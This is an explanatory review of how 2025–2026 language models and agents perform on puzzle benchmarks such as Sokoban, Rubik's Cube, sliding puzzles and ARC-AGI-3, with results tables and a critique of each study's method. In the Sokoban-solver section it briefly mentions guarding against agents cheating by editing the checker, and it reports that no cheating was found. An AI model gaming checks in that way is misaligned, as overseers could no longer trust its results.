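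The program test shows that the models can produce the method for Tower of Hanoi, but the other tests show that the models of 2025 could not carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on whether "reasoning" includes careful execution as well as finding a method. *LEAD* (2026) helps to locate such errors. Its prompt contains the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model must write each move and the resulting position. A checker can then tell a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly.

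### Where the limit lies in late 2026

The strongest recent models do much better. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested seven models on 4×4 sliding puzzles, in which the player moves numbered tiles into order using one empty space. Some boards had up to three blocked cells. Each model had to write a complete, shortest solution in one reply, without tools or any view of the board along the way. The main set had 320 boards that needed 10 to 40 moves, and a second set had 80 boards that needed 50 or 60. Every model tried each board three times.

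| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves | Extra moves | Solved, 50–60 moves | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 8 | 100% | 71 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 28 | 64% | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 31 | 67% | 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% | 19 | 10% | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 20 | 12% | 145 |

The extra moves are the average number beyond the shortest solution, among plans that worked. On the longer boards, Astra's plans averaged about 126 moves, and all 240 were correct. With an error rate of 1% per move, only 28% of plans that long would succeed. Over both sets, Astra wrote about 62,000 moves without an error that made a plan fail, so its chance of making such an error on any one move is probably below 1 in 20,000. The rate may be this low because the model can check and repair a plan in its reasoning before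 it answers.

This result is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling of 19 to 31 steps. Sliding puzzles also involve rearranging items, and three models from two companies solved all of them at twice that length. The ceiling may describe the models that Guo and colleagues tested, but it does not hold for all current models. Astra also did well as an agent on the long visual puzzles of *LongPuzzleBench*.

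Even the best models still do somewhat worse on puzzles that need longer solutions. On boards that need 10 or 20 moves, the shortest solution was on average about 94% as long as Astra's plan, but on boards that need 40 moves it was 63% as long. Although the prompt asked for a shortest solution, Astra found one in only 27% of its attempts on the main set. Its extra moves would make it fail some puzzles under a tight move limit.

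Cheng and Ling split each model's overall score into three factors: the share of plans with no illegal move, the share of those legal plans that reach the goal, and the average ratio of the shortest length to the actual length among the successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the main set, that gives

0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 = 0.466

Illegal moves were rare even for the weaker models. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 384 failures on the main set, 338 were legal plans that ended in the wrong position. Cheng and Ling describe this as a failure of coordination, but losing track of the tiles could produce the same result. The empty space can move in any direction except off the board or into a blocked cell, so a model that tracks only the space can still write legal moves.

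Two features make these boards easier than they could be. Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution that never moves a tile away from its place. Sliding puzzles also have no dead ends, because the player can undo any move. In Sokoban, a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a plan with 71 unnecessary moves would have many chances to make such a push. Cheng and Ling name Sokoban as the next puzzle to test this way.

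## Do code, solvers and simulators make up the difference?

Cheng and Ling's models had to work out every move in text and send a complete plan. Other agents are allowed to write and run code, call a solver that a person wrote, or try moves in a simulator before making them in the real puzzle.

Code should be enough for the small puzzles. A 6×6 Sokoban board with one box has at most 16 × 15 = 240 arrangements of player and box, and one with two boxes has at most 1,680, so a short program can search them all in a fraction of a second. On harder puzzles, the agent has to write a program that searches well, and the results range from total failure to a new record.

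### CubeBench

*CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on the standard 3×3×3 Rubik's Cube. The agent could write and run Python code that turned the cube, whereas in Anand and Shareghi's similarly named test the models chose every turn themselves.

The agent saw the cube either as a string of 54 letters, one per sticker, or as a picture of the whole cube unfolded flat, of one face, or of the three faces that meet at a corner. In the last two cases, it could change its viewpoint.

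A solver program measured each cube's depth, the length of its shortest solution, counting a half turn as one move. Short tasks had depths of 1 to 4, and long tasks had depths of 8, 12, 16 and 20. No cube needs more than 20 moves. Each score covers 20 cubes, five at each depth, so one more solved cube raises it by 0.05.

The agent had 20 steps and 30 minutes. In each step it wrote reasoning and a block of code, then read the output. One block can turn the cube thousands of times, so the step limit doesn't cap the number of turns. GPT-5 averaged 85,869 turns on the short tasks in string form, while Grok-4 averaged fewer than four. The table shows scores on the short tasks.

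| Model | String | Unfolded picture | One face | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Grok-4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Seven of the 17 models solved none of the short cube tasks in string form, and every model scored zero on the long tasks in every form. A small conventional network that Gao and colleagues trained on the cube matched GPT-5, scoring 0.75 on the short string-form tasks and zero on the long ones, although it had only 16 turns for each short task.

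Most of GPT-5's score came from its search programs. When Gao and colleagues made the agents send plain lists of moves instead of code, GPT-5's score on the short strings fell from 0.75 to 0.25, which is what it would get by solving only the cubes one move from solved. GPT-OSS-120B, which also searched heavily, fell from 0.20 to zero. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had made few turns with code. Without it, Grok-4 solved two more cubes and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one more.

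### Hints and ready-made solvers

Gao and colleagues then gave the agents a number after each turn as a hint to whether the cube had improved. One version counted solved faces, another counted stickers in the right place, and a third counted how many of the seven stages of a beginner's solving method were complete. The table shows GPT-5's scores on short tasks.

| Hint | String | Unfolded picture | One face | Corner |
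|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Solved faces | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correct stickers | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Stages completed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The hints helped GPT-5 most with pictures, probably because they let it ignore the picture. In one corner-view game, its program tried sequences of up to three turns, kept those that raised the number, and fetched the picture only at the end.

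With the string, GPT-5 could already read the whole cube, and the hints sometimes misled it. In one game it spent six steps trying and failing to raise the number of completed stages. It then stopped following the hint, wrote a search for the first stage of the beginner's method, and completed that stage immediately.

The sticker-count hint helped Claude Sonnet 4 on short strings (0.05 to 0.25), while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing from any hint. No hint helped any of the three models on a long task.

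A ready-made solver had a much larger effect. Gao and colleagues gave the agents a program based on Herbert Kociemba's two-phase method. The program first brings the cube to a position that can be solved with a reduced set of moves, then solves it using only those moves. It uses large tables of distances to decide which branches of the search to abandon.

The program expects the stickers in a different order from the one the environment uses. In one version of the test the agent had to convert the string itself, and in another the tool converted it.

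| Model | Help | String, short | String, long | Unfolded picture, short | Unfolded picture, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | Solver | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | Solver and conversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solver | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solver and conversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
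| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Solver | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Solver and conversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of skill at the cube, because with the string and the automatic conversion, the agent only copies 54 letters into a function and carries out the moves it returns.

Converting the string took more skill. In one game the solver rejected GPT-5's string because it included edge pieces that don't exist on a cube. GPT-5 then wrote a program that tried all 4⁶ = 4,096 ways of rotating the six faces, found one that gave twelve valid edges, and solved the cube.

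Solvers didn't help with the corner view, where all three models scored zero. GPT-5 read flat pictures by sampling the colour at the centre of each sticker, but this failed on the slanted faces. In one corner-view game, the string it wrote to describe the cube didn't have nine stickers of each colour, so the solver rejected it. A model with a solver doesn't have to plan, but it still has to describe the puzzle correctly, and GPT-5-mini also made mistakes there when *SokoBench* gave it a planner.

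### Why the agents' own search programs failed

Gao and colleagues conclude from the models' scores of zero on long tasks that the models can't track a cube's state over many moves. But an agent that runs code can have its program track the state. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote solvers, and the ones Gao and colleagues show failed mainly because of poor algorithms and programming errors.

A search program has to know where each turn sends each of the 54 stickers, and GPT-5 found this out by experiment. For each kind of turn, it scrambled the cube seven times and recorded all the colours before and after the turn. This gave every position a list of seven colours from before the turn and another from after it. If position 12's list after the turn matched position 30's list before it, the turn moves the sticker from position 30 to position 12. Six colours allow 6⁷ = 279,936 different lists, so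 two positions rarely share one.

In that game GPT-5 went on to solve the cube with a beam search that kept only the 1,500 most promising positions at each depth, judged by how many stickers were in place. Gao and colleagues label the cube as depth 8, which contradicts their result of zero for long tasks, but the solution took four turns, so the label is probably wrong. Counting stickers is a poor guide when the cube is far from solved, because good moves often displace stickers that were already in place.

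For a cube at depth 12, GPT-5 tried a program that would list every position within five turns of the solved cube, then search up to five turns from the scrambled cube for a match. This could find solutions of at most ten turns, and its second attempt would have raised the limit to eleven, so neither could have solved this cube even if the program had worked.

The program didn't work as planned either. It never turned the same face twice in a row, which rules out most half turns. Its list held 9,732 positions, exactly how many such a search finds within four turns, while about 105,000 positions lie within five turns. The Python interpreter then stopped the second attempt for taking too long.

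A correct search from both the scrambled and solved states would have solved the cubes at depth 8, with each side searching four moves. There are 18 possible first moves, counting half turns, and 15 useful moves after each one, so each side has at most 18 × 15³ = 60,750 sequences to check. At depth 20, each side would have to search ten moves, or about 700 billion sequences, so a solver needs something like Kociemba's method. None of the printed programs attempted that.

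GPT-OSS-120B also tried the layer-by-layer method that people learn. This method needs hardly any search, but it requires an exact list of which stickers are next to each other, and the model got that list wrong. It detected the mistake and rewrote the whole program, but the new version also failed.

Newer models can write the missing program. In Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), five systems each had one attempt at writing a complete cube solver using only Python's standard library. Two were Sakana products that pass requests to other companies' models. The other three were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the report doesn't identify which score belongs to which of them.

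Both Sakana systems and one of the other three models wrote programs that solved all 300 test cubes, in about 20 or 21 moves on average. The other two programs crashed before solving any. Sakana AI has an interest in this result, but an independent cube simulator checked the solutions. A crash may come from a small bug that an agent could try to fix if it could run its own code. CubeBench's zero scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents with code can do at the end of 2026.

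### Trying moves in a simulator

Qian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models with and without a simulator, an exact copy of the puzzle in which the models could try moves. The table shows their results on FrozenLake and the share of grids on which each model called the simulator at least once. In the runs without it, the models weren't told that it existed.

| Model | Called the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
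|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 81% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66% | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Four models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. If there were 64 grids, as there seem to have been for Sokoban, GPT-5 called the simulator on 13 of them and solved about eight more than before. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called it on 42 and solved about ten fewer. Changes of three or four percentage points would be two or three grids and could be chance.

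On Sokoban, GPT-5-mini called the simulator on 88% of boards and Llama-4-Maverick on all of them, but neither solved more than 3%. Across all four tasks, which also included navigating a building and moving objects with a robot arm, the share of episodes with at least one simulator call ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to almost 100% for Llama-4-Maverick.

Success fell as the number of simulator calls rose, though this may be because models call the simulator more often on harder grids. Qian and colleagues also observe that models used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and they suggest simulating several options and choosing the best.

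A simple loop that tried every move from every square it reached in the simulator would find a path across any small frozen lake that has one. GPT-5's programs in CubeBench tested moves in this way on the real cube, making a turn, checking the result and undoing it. Qian and colleagues' agents had to request each simulated move themselves and decide how to use the result, and most did this badly.

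An agent can also write its own simulator. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared versions of a coding agent on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that don't explain their rules. Every version could run code. One only had to keep notes on the game in words, and another also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The fullest version also had to simplify its program and check it by replaying every recorded move and comparing each resulting picture with the real one.

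The score combines levels completed with the number of actions taken, relative to people playing for the first time. GPT-5.5 at its higher effort setting scored 72.5 with notes, 69.7 with a simulator and 74.8 with the fullest version. At the lower setting, the three scores were 58.9, 51.2 and 65.6. So having to maintain a simulator didn't by itself help GPT-5.5, and more reasoning effort usually mattered more than the version of the agent. Each score comes from a single run.

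The fullest version scored highest with every model and setting in the main study, though sometimes narrowly and with much higher token use. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version with notes completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The model came out after the games did, so its training data may have included them.

### A Sokoban solver written by Claude agents

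The strongest result for agents with code comes from a programmer's personal project. Healey's *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (2026) describes Soksolv, a program written entirely by Claude agents. It has solved 24 levels that no program had solved before.

Healey tested Soksolv on the two collections of levels that authors of Sokoban solvers normally use. With ten minutes per level, it solved 10 more of the 3,272 levels in the Large Test Suite than its leading rival, *Festival*, and 18 more of the 10,043 in the Open Test Suite. *Festival*, by Yaron Shoham, was the first program to solve all 90 levels of an older benchmark, XSokoban. On levels that other solvers can also solve, Soksolv took less than a third of the total time.

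The leads are only 0.3% and 0.2% of the levels, but earlier programs had already solved almost all the easier ones. These levels are far bigger than the boards in the agent studies. On average they have 16 boxes and take about 830 moves to solve, 160 of which are pushes.

The work ran for 14 days in one session of Claude Opus 5.5, which handed tasks to about 430 other agents. The model use would have cost about $3,500 at the normal price, though Healey had a $100 subscription. Experiments and tests used 15,000 processor-hours, equal to about 45 processors running continuously for the two weeks.

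Soksolv searches over pushes alone, since walking only changes which boxes the player can reach. If a box is in a tunnel and can only go straight on, the program treats the whole run of pushes as one decision. It stores each position once, however the player reached it, and abandons positions that can no longer be solved, such as those with a box stuck in a corner.

Healey wrote no code but did much of the thinking about how to run the project. He set the goal and required the agents to test one idea at a time against the best version so far. He banned machine learning, hard-coded solutions to particular levels, and reading the code of rival solvers. He dictated instructions throughout, doing about half of the work from his phone. Years earlier he had written a simple solver by hand, and in his article about it, *Building and Solving Sokoban*, he called complex puzzles "out of reach for automated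 solvers".

Healey's most important contribution was probably the checking. A separate program, which the agents weren't allowed to edit, replayed every solution move by move on the original level. The agents' rules for abandoning hopeless Sokoban positions also had to pass a test on 2,632 known solutions, and a rule failed if it would have discarded any position along one of them. The test caught two wrong rules without anyone having to understand them. Healey feared that the agents would cheat but found no sign of it.

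The project shows that agents can improve a program over hundreds of experiments when there is a clear score and a reliable check. It is weaker evidence that they understand how to play Sokoban, because the program makes the moves and Healey didn't test whether the same models could solve a level in text. Although the models were banned from reading rivals' code, they could still draw on whatever they had learned about Sokoban solvers in training.

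The agents also improved the solver using the same collections that Healey used for the final comparison, so some of the lead may come from tuning to those levels. The 24 new solutions would still be correct, because the checker replayed them.

Agents have built other kinds of solver with similar help. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver handles only one type of problem, on which it solved nearly as many test cases as the established solvers z3 and cvc5.

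People supplied a precise description of the input format, limits on time and memory, and tools that generated test cases and shrank failing cases to small examples. The agent had most trouble producing proofs that a proof checker would accept. It needed a lot of human guidance with these, and its proofs still fail on some problems. Healey's agents had an easier standard to meet, because anyone can check a Sokoban solution by playing it through.

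## Can agents learn the rules when they are not told them?

Healey's agents had the rules of Sokoban before they wrote any code, and most puzzle benchmarks include the rules in the prompt. An agent without the rules has to act to find out what the symbols stand for, what each action does and what counts as winning.

An agent given a Sokoban board with no explanation sees a `P`, an `X` and an `O` among `#` signs and underscores. If it walks into the `X`, the `X` moves, and if it walks away, the `X` stays where it is. But the agent can't tell whether it wins when the `X` reaches the `O` or when the `P` does until it has tried both. A push into a corner can't be undone and ruins the attempt, so the agent may need several attempts and has to remember what it learned from each.

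Hiding the rules makes a stricter test of generalisation because practice on one type of puzzle helps less. A model that reads "push all boxes onto targets" can use what it learned about Sokoban in training. If the rules are hidden, that knowledge helps only if the model recognises the game from its grid. Otherwise it has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is a more general skill. SCOUT's small networks also learn without stated rules, but each needs a great many games of one puzzle and learns nothing it could use on another.

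### Frozen Lake and Sokoban without instructions

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, by a team at Microsoft Research, removes the rules from the prompts for Frozen Lake and Sokoban. The usual Frozen Lake prompt explains that `H` is a hole and `G` the goal, and the usual Sokoban prompt explains pushing. The team replaced both with the same short text, which states that the player is `P`, should reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and can move up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The agent still gets some help in words, because after every move the environment returns the new map and a sentence on what happened, for example that the player hit a wall or fell into a hole.

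Learning takes place in two stages. In the first, the model plays 15 to 50 games and writes notes on the rules and strategies that would explain the results. It gets no reward or score, only the text of the games. In the second stage, training builds the notes into the model. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the notes in its prompt. The student, which starts as the same model, does not. The student writes a reply y to a position x, and training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities at each of its T tokens:

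L(θ) = (1/T) · Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | notes, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the student and teacher give the same probabilities. Suppose the player is above a hole and the student gives Right and Down a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher, with notes in its prompt about avoiding `H`, gives Right 0.9 and Down 0.1. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the student shifts to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. After training, the model no longer needs the notes in its prompt, and it can play again and write new ones.

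The table shows the percentage of test maps solved, averaged over ten runs on 128 maps. The Frozen Lake grid is 3×3 with two holes, and the Sokoban grid is 6×6 with one box.

| | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| With its own notes in the prompt | 18.2 | 23.8 |
| After training, without notes | 21.4 | 31.1 |

A second round of play and training raised the Frozen Lake score further for each of the three model sizes tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The written notes were essential. When the model had raw records of past Sokoban games in its prompt instead of notes, it solved 10.9% of puzzles, and after training on those records it solved only 7.8%. The small model also did better with its own notes than with notes from the larger Qwen3-4B. With Qwen3-4B's notes, it scored 22.7% on Frozen Lake after training. The team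 suggests that a stronger model's notes may contain strategies the smaller one can't carry out.

These gains are weaker evidence of rule discovery than they look. The Sokoban notes that the team published are wrong. They describe the `X` as an obstacle and the aim as walking to the `O`, and they never mention pushing. This mistake probably comes from the replacement prompt, which tells the player to "reach the goal". The score nearly tripled anyway, perhaps because the notes also include advice to check each move against the board, or because a player heading straight for the `O` sometimes pushes a box onto it.

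On Frozen Lake the problem is that the grid is so small. The original instructions put the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. If the maps follow these instructions, the two holes can only go in seven squares, which gives 21 possible maps, two of them without a safe path. The 128 test maps must then include duplicates, and the model has almost certainly seen all of them in the 1,280 or more games of a training round.

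The study also includes no run with the rules provided. In the studies described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B was given the rules and solved between 7% and 35% of one-box Sokoban boards, so the lack of rules may not be the main reason Qwen3-4B started at 7.5%.

### Training agents to use several attempts

An agent that learns rules by acting needs to do better on its second attempt than on its first. Two studies train for this with meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for improving over repeated attempts at the same task. Both state the rules of Sokoban in the prompt, including a warning about corners, so they test how well agents learn from failure, not whether they can discover rules.

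In LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, the agent plays an episode. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan, then starts again from the same position with the record and the reflection in its prompt. It has three attempts in training and stops when it succeeds. The training signal for an action adds the rewards of later attempts, discounted by 0.6 for each attempt in between, to the reward g of its own attempt:

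G₁ = g₁ + 0.6 · g₂ + 0.36 · g₃

Suppose the agent fails twice and then wins, earning a reward of 10. Ignoring a smaller discount within each attempt, LaMer gives the actions of the third attempt 10, those of the second 6 and those of the first 3.6. It therefore rewards a failed attempt that helps a later one, whereas ordinary RL treats the three attempts as unrelated and gives the first two nothing. LaMer trains the reflections in the same way. Winning on the first attempt still earns 10, so the agent has no reason to fail on purpose.

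The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary RL algorithm in the study. GiGPO resembles GRPO but also compares actions taken in the same state. LaMer and GiGPO both trained Qwen3-4B on the same number of games. The scores are percentages of tasks solved within one attempt and within three.

| Environment | GiGPO, one | GiGPO, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
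| Sokoban, two boxes | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |

The GiGPO agent gains only two or three points from two extra attempts, which fits the exploration collapse that Chen and colleagues describe. LaMer gains 13.5 points on Sokoban, 21 on WebShop and 30 on Minesweeper. This order makes sense because a failed attempt at Minesweeper or WebShop reveals information the agent couldn't see at the start, such as where a mine is or what a product page contains. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so an agent that already has the rules learns little from failing except that one plan doesn't work. It would learn much more if the rules were hidden, but neither study tested this.

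Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of ALFWorld household task and tested them on two others. On tasks that involve cooling an object, LaMer solved 81.0% and ordinary RL 58.1%. On tasks with two objects, the scores were 50.2% and 36.0%.

The training matters more than access to earlier attempts and reflections. When the GiGPO agent also received these, its three-attempt score rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and fell slightly on WebShop, to 74.0%. On Sokoban, a LaMer agent scored 34.8% with only the raw record of its attempts and 56.4% with only its reflections. On WebShop the two scores were close, at 89.3% and 92.8%. With LaMer, Llama-3.1-8B gained less than three points on Sokoban from its second and third attempts, and training took about twice as long as ordinary RL because the attempts have to run one after another.

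Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, argue that the agent should care only about its last attempt. They reward each attempt by how much it improves on the one before, with the score before the first attempt set to zero. Over three attempts with scores R₁, R₂ and R₃, the total is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Suppose a win earns 10 and running out of moves earns 0. An agent that wins first and then fails twice gets 10, −10 and 0, a total of zero. An agent that fails twice and then wins gets 10. The agent can therefore spend its early attempts on gathering information. This also suits games against an opponent, such as tic-tac-toe and a three-card form of poker, where the agent has to find out how the opponent plays. The final scores, again with Qwen3-4B, are:

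| Method | Sokoban | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 71.9 | 79.7 | 88.3 |
| LaMer | 68.8 | 70.3 | 89.8 |
| MAGE | 77.3 | 100.0 | 91.4 |

The figures are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, so MAGE's lead over GiGPO is seven boards on Sokoban, four tasks on ALFWorld and 26 on WebShop. Only the WebShop lead is clearly more than chance. LaMer does worse than GiGPO on two of the three environments, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found, so the benefit of meta-reinforcement learning seems to depend a good deal on the set-up. After training on two-box Sokoban, MAGE's agent solved 46.1% of three-box boards.

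Even the WebShop result, where the agent went from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth, is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues label the table as the success rate in the final episode but define their measure as at least one success in the first k attempts. If the measure counts any success so far, five independent attempts with a 66.4% chance each would give 1 − 0.336⁵, or 99.6%, without any learning between them.

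### ARC-AGI-3

Sokoban and Frozen Lake are old games that a model may recognise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses new games. At each step the agent receives a 64×64 grid of numbers, each representing one of 16 colours, and a list of the actions it may take. It gets no rules, stated goal or partial rewards. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from the spring of 2026, reports 135 games, which the foundation divides into public, semi-private and fully private sets. People who tried the games could solve all of them.

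The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number first-time human players take. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as they did. Time spent reasoning doesn't count, but wasted actions do, so an agent that solves every level by long trial and error, the way conventional networks learn, scores below 100%.

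*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. Scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest, which the foundation released on December 4. The table shows scores in percent under two test set-ups.

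| Model | Month of report | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The two columns differ in the harness, the program that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI had complained about this difference in the summer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison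 fair.

Under the standard harness, a model may work out a rule and then lose it because it didn't write it down. This seems to explain much of GPT-6 Astra's lower score there. At settings of reasoning effort from medium to maximum, it scored between 38.6% and 62.7% under the standard harness and at least 98.4% with the adapter. The standard score therefore depends heavily on how well a model keeps notes, and the adapter score is better evidence of whether it can discover the rules at all. A run at maximum effort also cost less with the adapter, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

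ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, which it used to track the state and plan its moves. In one game, it recorded the level, which way a hub was facing and the lengths of the mechanisms. The critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but added that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

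A harness can also force a model to work this way. Zeng and colleagues built one that requires the model to write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this harness and 95.35% with it. The second score is somewhat inflated, because they reran at higher effort any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Rodionov's agents also wrote simulators for the public games but gained much less from doing so, so the details of the harness probably matter.

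Some open models also do well, not only large commercial ones. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning entries are open source and run offline. Its leading entry in June was, according to ARC Prize, a small open model that turned the game state into Python variables and played by writing and running code.

These results are the strongest evidence so far that language models can handle symbolic puzzles they weren't trained on. The states are grids of numbers, which are very different from ordinary prose, and the rules are both new and hidden. However, the models may have practised on similar games. The semi-private games are not published, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but the public games have been available since March, and a developer could train a model on many games of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such practice raises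 scores on logic puzzles the model has never seen. If that happened here, the models would have learned how to explore games like these, a narrower skill than learning the rules of any new environment.

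## What do these benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar grid game. Most people want agents for other work, such as repairing software or handling email. How much we can learn about that work from a puzzle score depends on which abilities the puzzle requires and how researchers ran the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes this with terms from psychological testing. A test has content validity if its tasks represent every important aspect of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance.

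### Which abilities each task requires

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), a set of six games for testing language agents, includes a table that shows which skills each game requires. The table below does the same for the five puzzles and the two text tasks. "Yes" means that solutions generally depend on the skill, "some" means that it matters only in some versions or to a small degree, and a dash means that a solution doesn't need it.

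| Ability | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku | Rubik's Cube | 2048 | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a layout | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Predicting a move's effect | yes | yes | some | yes | yes | some | some |
| Avoiding irreversible mistakes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | some | – |
| Handling chance | – | some | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Satisfying constraints | some | – | yes | – | – | yes | some |
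| Tracking a rotating object | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Searching for information | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Using everyday knowledge | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Interpreting a request | – | – | – | – | – | yes | some |

In all five puzzles, a symbol's position matters as much as which symbol it is. The text tasks describe their states in sentences, and the order of the drawers or search results has no geometric meaning.

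The benchmarks differ in how much an agent must predict about the effects of its moves. A push in Sokoban moves the player and the box together, a slide in 2048 can move every tile, and one turn of a 2×2 cube moves 12 of its 24 stickers. FrozenLake is simpler, but the agent still has to predict each step of its path. A Sudoku entry changes one cell but also rules out digits in others. WebShop's buttons are labelled with what they do, and in ALFWorld the agent mainly has to know the order of actions, such as taking a mug before washing it.

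The benchmarks differ in whether an agent can undo its mistakes. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target makes the puzzle unsolvable, and in FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the game. Moves in 2048 can't be undone, and the game ends when the board is full and no tiles can merge. In WebShop, only the purchase is final. An ALFWorld agent can pick an object up again, a Rubik's Cube player can reverse any turn, and the Sudoku prompt used by Wang, Ma and colleagues lets the player change any digit except those given at the start.

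The benchmarks differ in how much they involve chance. Random tiles appear throughout 2048, while FrozenLake involves chance only in its slippery versions. An ALFWorld agent doesn't know where objects are, but its actions have fixed results.

Sudoku consists almost entirely of constraints, but other benchmarks have them too. A WebShop purchase must match the product type, attributes, options and price. In two-box Sokoban, each box needs its own target, and the first box may block the second. Some ALFWorld tasks require two objects, or one that is clean or hot.

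The remaining rows separate the puzzles from the text tasks almost completely. Only the cube requires the agent to track an object as it turns. The text tasks are the only ones where the agent has to look for hidden things, or where the ordinary meanings of words help, such as knowing that a microwave heats food. WebShop's requests vary in wording, ALFWorld's follow templates such as "put a pillow in armchair", and a puzzle's goal is the same every time.

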